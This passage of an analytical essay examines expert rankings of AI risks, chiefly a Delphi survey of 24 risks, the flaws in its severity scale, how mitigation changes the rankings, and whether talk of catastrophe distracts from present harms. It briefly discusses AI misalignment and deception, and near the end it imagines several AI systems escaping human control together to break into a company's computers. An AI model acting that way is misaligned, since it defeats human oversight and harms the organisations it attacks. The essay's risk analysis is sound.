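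Boyd and Wilson want governments to stop using the grid and rank risks by expected harm, using agreed scenarios, periods and discount rates. That would prevent the errors Cox identified and restore attention to the largest dangers. It would not settle how much fairness, reversibility or future people should count, so they want the public to debate the assumptions before anyone ranks the risks.

### Twenty-four risks from artificial intelligence

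For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. These range from biased decisions and fraud to AI systems that help people develop weapons. The researchers used the Delphi technique, in which the experts first answered in September 2025 and could then revise their answers in October and November. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts.

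For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five grades of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), over the next five years. This avoids one weakness of the British register, because an expert can record that a danger will probably do moderate harm and might do enormous harm. If p₁ is the probability of grade 1, and so on, then

mean severity = 1p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅

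The experts did this for two scenarios. In the first, "business as usual", nobody adds any new measures against AI risks. In the second, organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. The five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual appear here with AI misalignment, in which AI systems act against human goals or values:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with mitigation | Experts in that field |
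|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | 71 |
| Misalignment | Below 3.44 | About 17% | 9% | 125 |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means that companies or states race to release AI systems before they are safe.

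The first three risks have the same mean severity. Their chances of catastrophe differ, but these estimates are also uncertain. The 95 per cent interval is 16.9 to 26.4 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 12.0 to 21.6 per cent for competitive dynamics, so the two intervals overlap by nearly five points.

False information makes the top five and misalignment does not, even though the experts thought misalignment more likely to cause a catastrophe. An invented pair of risks shows how this can happen:

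| Grade | Risk F | Risk M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | 0% | 10% |
| 2 Minor | 10% | 15% |
| 3 Substantial | 45% | 30% |
| 4 Severe | 35% | 25% |
| 5 Catastrophic | 10% | 20% |
| **Mean severity** | **3.45** | **3.30** |

F ranks higher because it will almost certainly do noticeable harm, whereas M may do very little. But averaging the grades treats the step from severe to catastrophic as no bigger than the step from negligible to minor. If a substantial harm kills 10 people, a severe one 10,000 and a catastrophe a million, F accounts for about 103,500 expected deaths and M for about 202,500, so M ranks first. Readers could cite the study to support putting either catastrophes or likely harms first, depending on which column they use.

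### A million deaths or 100 billion dollars

The researchers defined their grades for ten kinds of harm, including damage to the environment, democracy and privacy. For two of these, the upper grades are:

| Grade | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion |
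| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

An event reaches the top grade if it kills more than a million people or costs at least $100 billion. These thresholds equate each death with $100,000. The lowest US Department of Transportation figure that Shulman and Thornley used for the value of a life was $7 million, 70 times as much. The British government values preventing a road death at around £2 million. At $7 million a life, a $100 billion loss is as bad as about 14,000 deaths, which would be severe on this scale but not catastrophic.

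The implied price also falls from about $1 million per casualty at the bottom of grade 3 to $10,000 per death at the top of grade 4. A danger that mainly destroys wealth therefore reaches the top of the scale far more easily than one that mainly kills. Nobody can tell how much this affected the ranking, because each expert gave one set of probabilities for all ten kinds of harm together. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to picture or measure.

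The top grade also has no upper limit. A million deaths is enough to count as catastrophic and score a 5. Human extinction would kill 8,000 times as many people, not counting future generations, but gets the same score. So does a permanent authoritarian regime, which the researchers acknowledge might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Readers who think extinction should dominate the ranking therefore can't use the study to find out which risk is most likely to cause it.

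These definitions also affect the study's finding that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues compare this with forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. In one of those tournaments, an event had to kill about 800 million people to count as a catastrophe, so the difference in definitions may explain much of the gap. The researchers had first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after testing the survey on six experts, because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. After the change, a loss of $50 billion did not fall into any grade.

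Adding up the 18 results would also be a mistake. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against this calculation because the categories overlap. For instance, an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so a single disaster could count towards both.

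None of the ten kinds of harm on the scale covered suffering by AI systems themselves, so such suffering couldn't raise the score of "AI welfare", one of the 24 risks. Some experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. The researchers left this risk out of their charts and told readers not to take its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant.

### What changes with mitigation

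The experts rated every risk as less severe in the second scenario, but the order also changed. Competitive dynamics, which had shared first place on mean severity, fell to a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe. Environmental harm, which wasn't in the original top five, was at 12 per cent, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. Inequality and unemployment was at 11 per cent, as was power centralisation.

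The size of each fall isn't a reliable measure of tractability because, as Saeri and colleagues warn, a high estimate has more room to fall. Starting levels can't fully explain the differences, though, since competitive dynamics and power centralisation began at similar levels (16.6 and 18 per cent) but ended four percentage points apart. Perhaps the experts thought that rules could restrain a race more easily than they could break up concentrated power. But the survey described the mitigation in a single sentence, so different experts may have imagined different policies. The researchers didn't ask what any measure would cost or how well it would work, and they say that their priorities reflect perceived danger, not a cost-benefit analysis.

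The figure for environmental harm needs particular caution, because only 34 experts claimed knowledge of that field, fewer than for any other risk. It may also be hard to separate the damage done by data centres from what would happen anyway. When Slattery, one of the researchers, announced the study in *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered every source of each risk instead of AI alone. If they wouldn't, he suggested, AI might simply have become associated with dangers that already existed. The study can't rule this out, because it included no estimates for a world without AI.

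### Who answered, and what they agreed on

Each expert rated severity only in the fields they claimed to know, so the ranking compares the judgements of different groups. Specialists in a danger may be unusually worried about it, and if those in one field worry more than those in another, the ranking will partly reflect that difference. Saeri and colleagues also note that their experts had no record of accurate forecasting, that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more concerned than their colleagues, and that 79 per cent of the experts came from North America or Europe.

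The researchers asked all the experts to choose up to three of the 24 risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8 per cent, power centralisation by 23.5 per cent and disinformation by 22.1 per cent. The experts were far from unanimous, since picking three risks at random would have given each risk 12.5 per cent. Excessive reliance on AI came eighth on this question but only 20th by severity. Some experts may have been worried by something the severity scale didn't capture, or they may have known less about risks outside their own fields.

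The experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, where there is least evidence. They agreed more on who should act. For most risks, they assigned the main responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and they considered users and the public most vulnerable. An official could use that result without knowing whether competitive dynamics ranks first or third. Saeri and colleagues add that a single safeguard on an AI model, such as filtering its output, can reduce several risks at once. Baum and Barrett saw the same advantage in food stockpiles.

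### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics object to listing future AI catastrophes alongside present harms because they think the catastrophes take attention away from the harms. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", claimed that such talk distracts from real problems and helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

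The philosopher Huw Price, a former director of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, defended the people *Nature* had criticised. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He draws a comparison with the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, when managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of disaster, but its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

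Price concludes that anyone who wants to dismiss the danger should bear a heavier burden of proof. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. *Nature*'s editors could not have been certain that the risk was below that limit, especially when leading computer scientists disagreed with them.

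This is a good argument against dismissing a danger. It is similar to the insurance argument that the EPA's Science Advisory Board used in 1990, and has the same limit, because many dangers may be worth taking seriously and it gives no way to decide which should come first. Price answers the worry about distraction by arguing that people should deal with both kinds of risk together. He accepts that money and time are finite but thinks this favours a joint approach. That may be so where one safeguard helps with both, but a regulator with ten inspectors still has to decide what they will inspect. Neither Price nor the editorial tested whether talk of catastrophe crowds out other concerns.

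Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, published in 2025 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, headlines about its immediate effects on society, or headlines about its benefits, and then answered questions about how much various risks worried them.

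Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. The experiments had so many participants that a large distraction effect would probably have shown up. They are therefore strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that worrying more about catastrophe makes a reader worry less about immediate harms.

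These results are weaker evidence about politics, because reading headlines takes minutes and a public debate lasts for years. Participants can also report more worry about one danger without reporting less about another, but a parliament that spends a week on one bill has less time for others. A closer test would be to track how legislators spend their time, or to ask people to divide a fixed budget. In 2023 the researcher Erich Grunewald looked for signs of displacement in policy, online searches, social media followings and the funding of groups that work on present harms. He found some reason to think it had not happened, though none of his evidence was conclusive.

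In the newer Delphi study, experts could each name only three concerns. Their five most popular choices included both disinformation, which is already common, and dangerous capabilities, whose worst effects lie in the future. These experts also wanted developers and governments to take more responsibility, which doesn't fit *Nature*'s suggestion that fear of catastrophe weakens the case for regulation. But this shows only that people who study AI risk can both fear catastrophe and support regulation. Companies might still use talk of distant dangers to delay rules about present ones.

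Immediate and future dangers can also be hard to tell apart. If several AI systems, acting together outside human control, broke into a company's computers, the damage would be immediate, although people often discuss such a loss of control as a future danger. The Delphi study separately lists misalignment, dangerous capabilities and risks from groups of AI agents, and the attack could belong under any of them. British officials would have a similar difficulty, because they class AI as a chronic risk and a cyberattack as an acute one.
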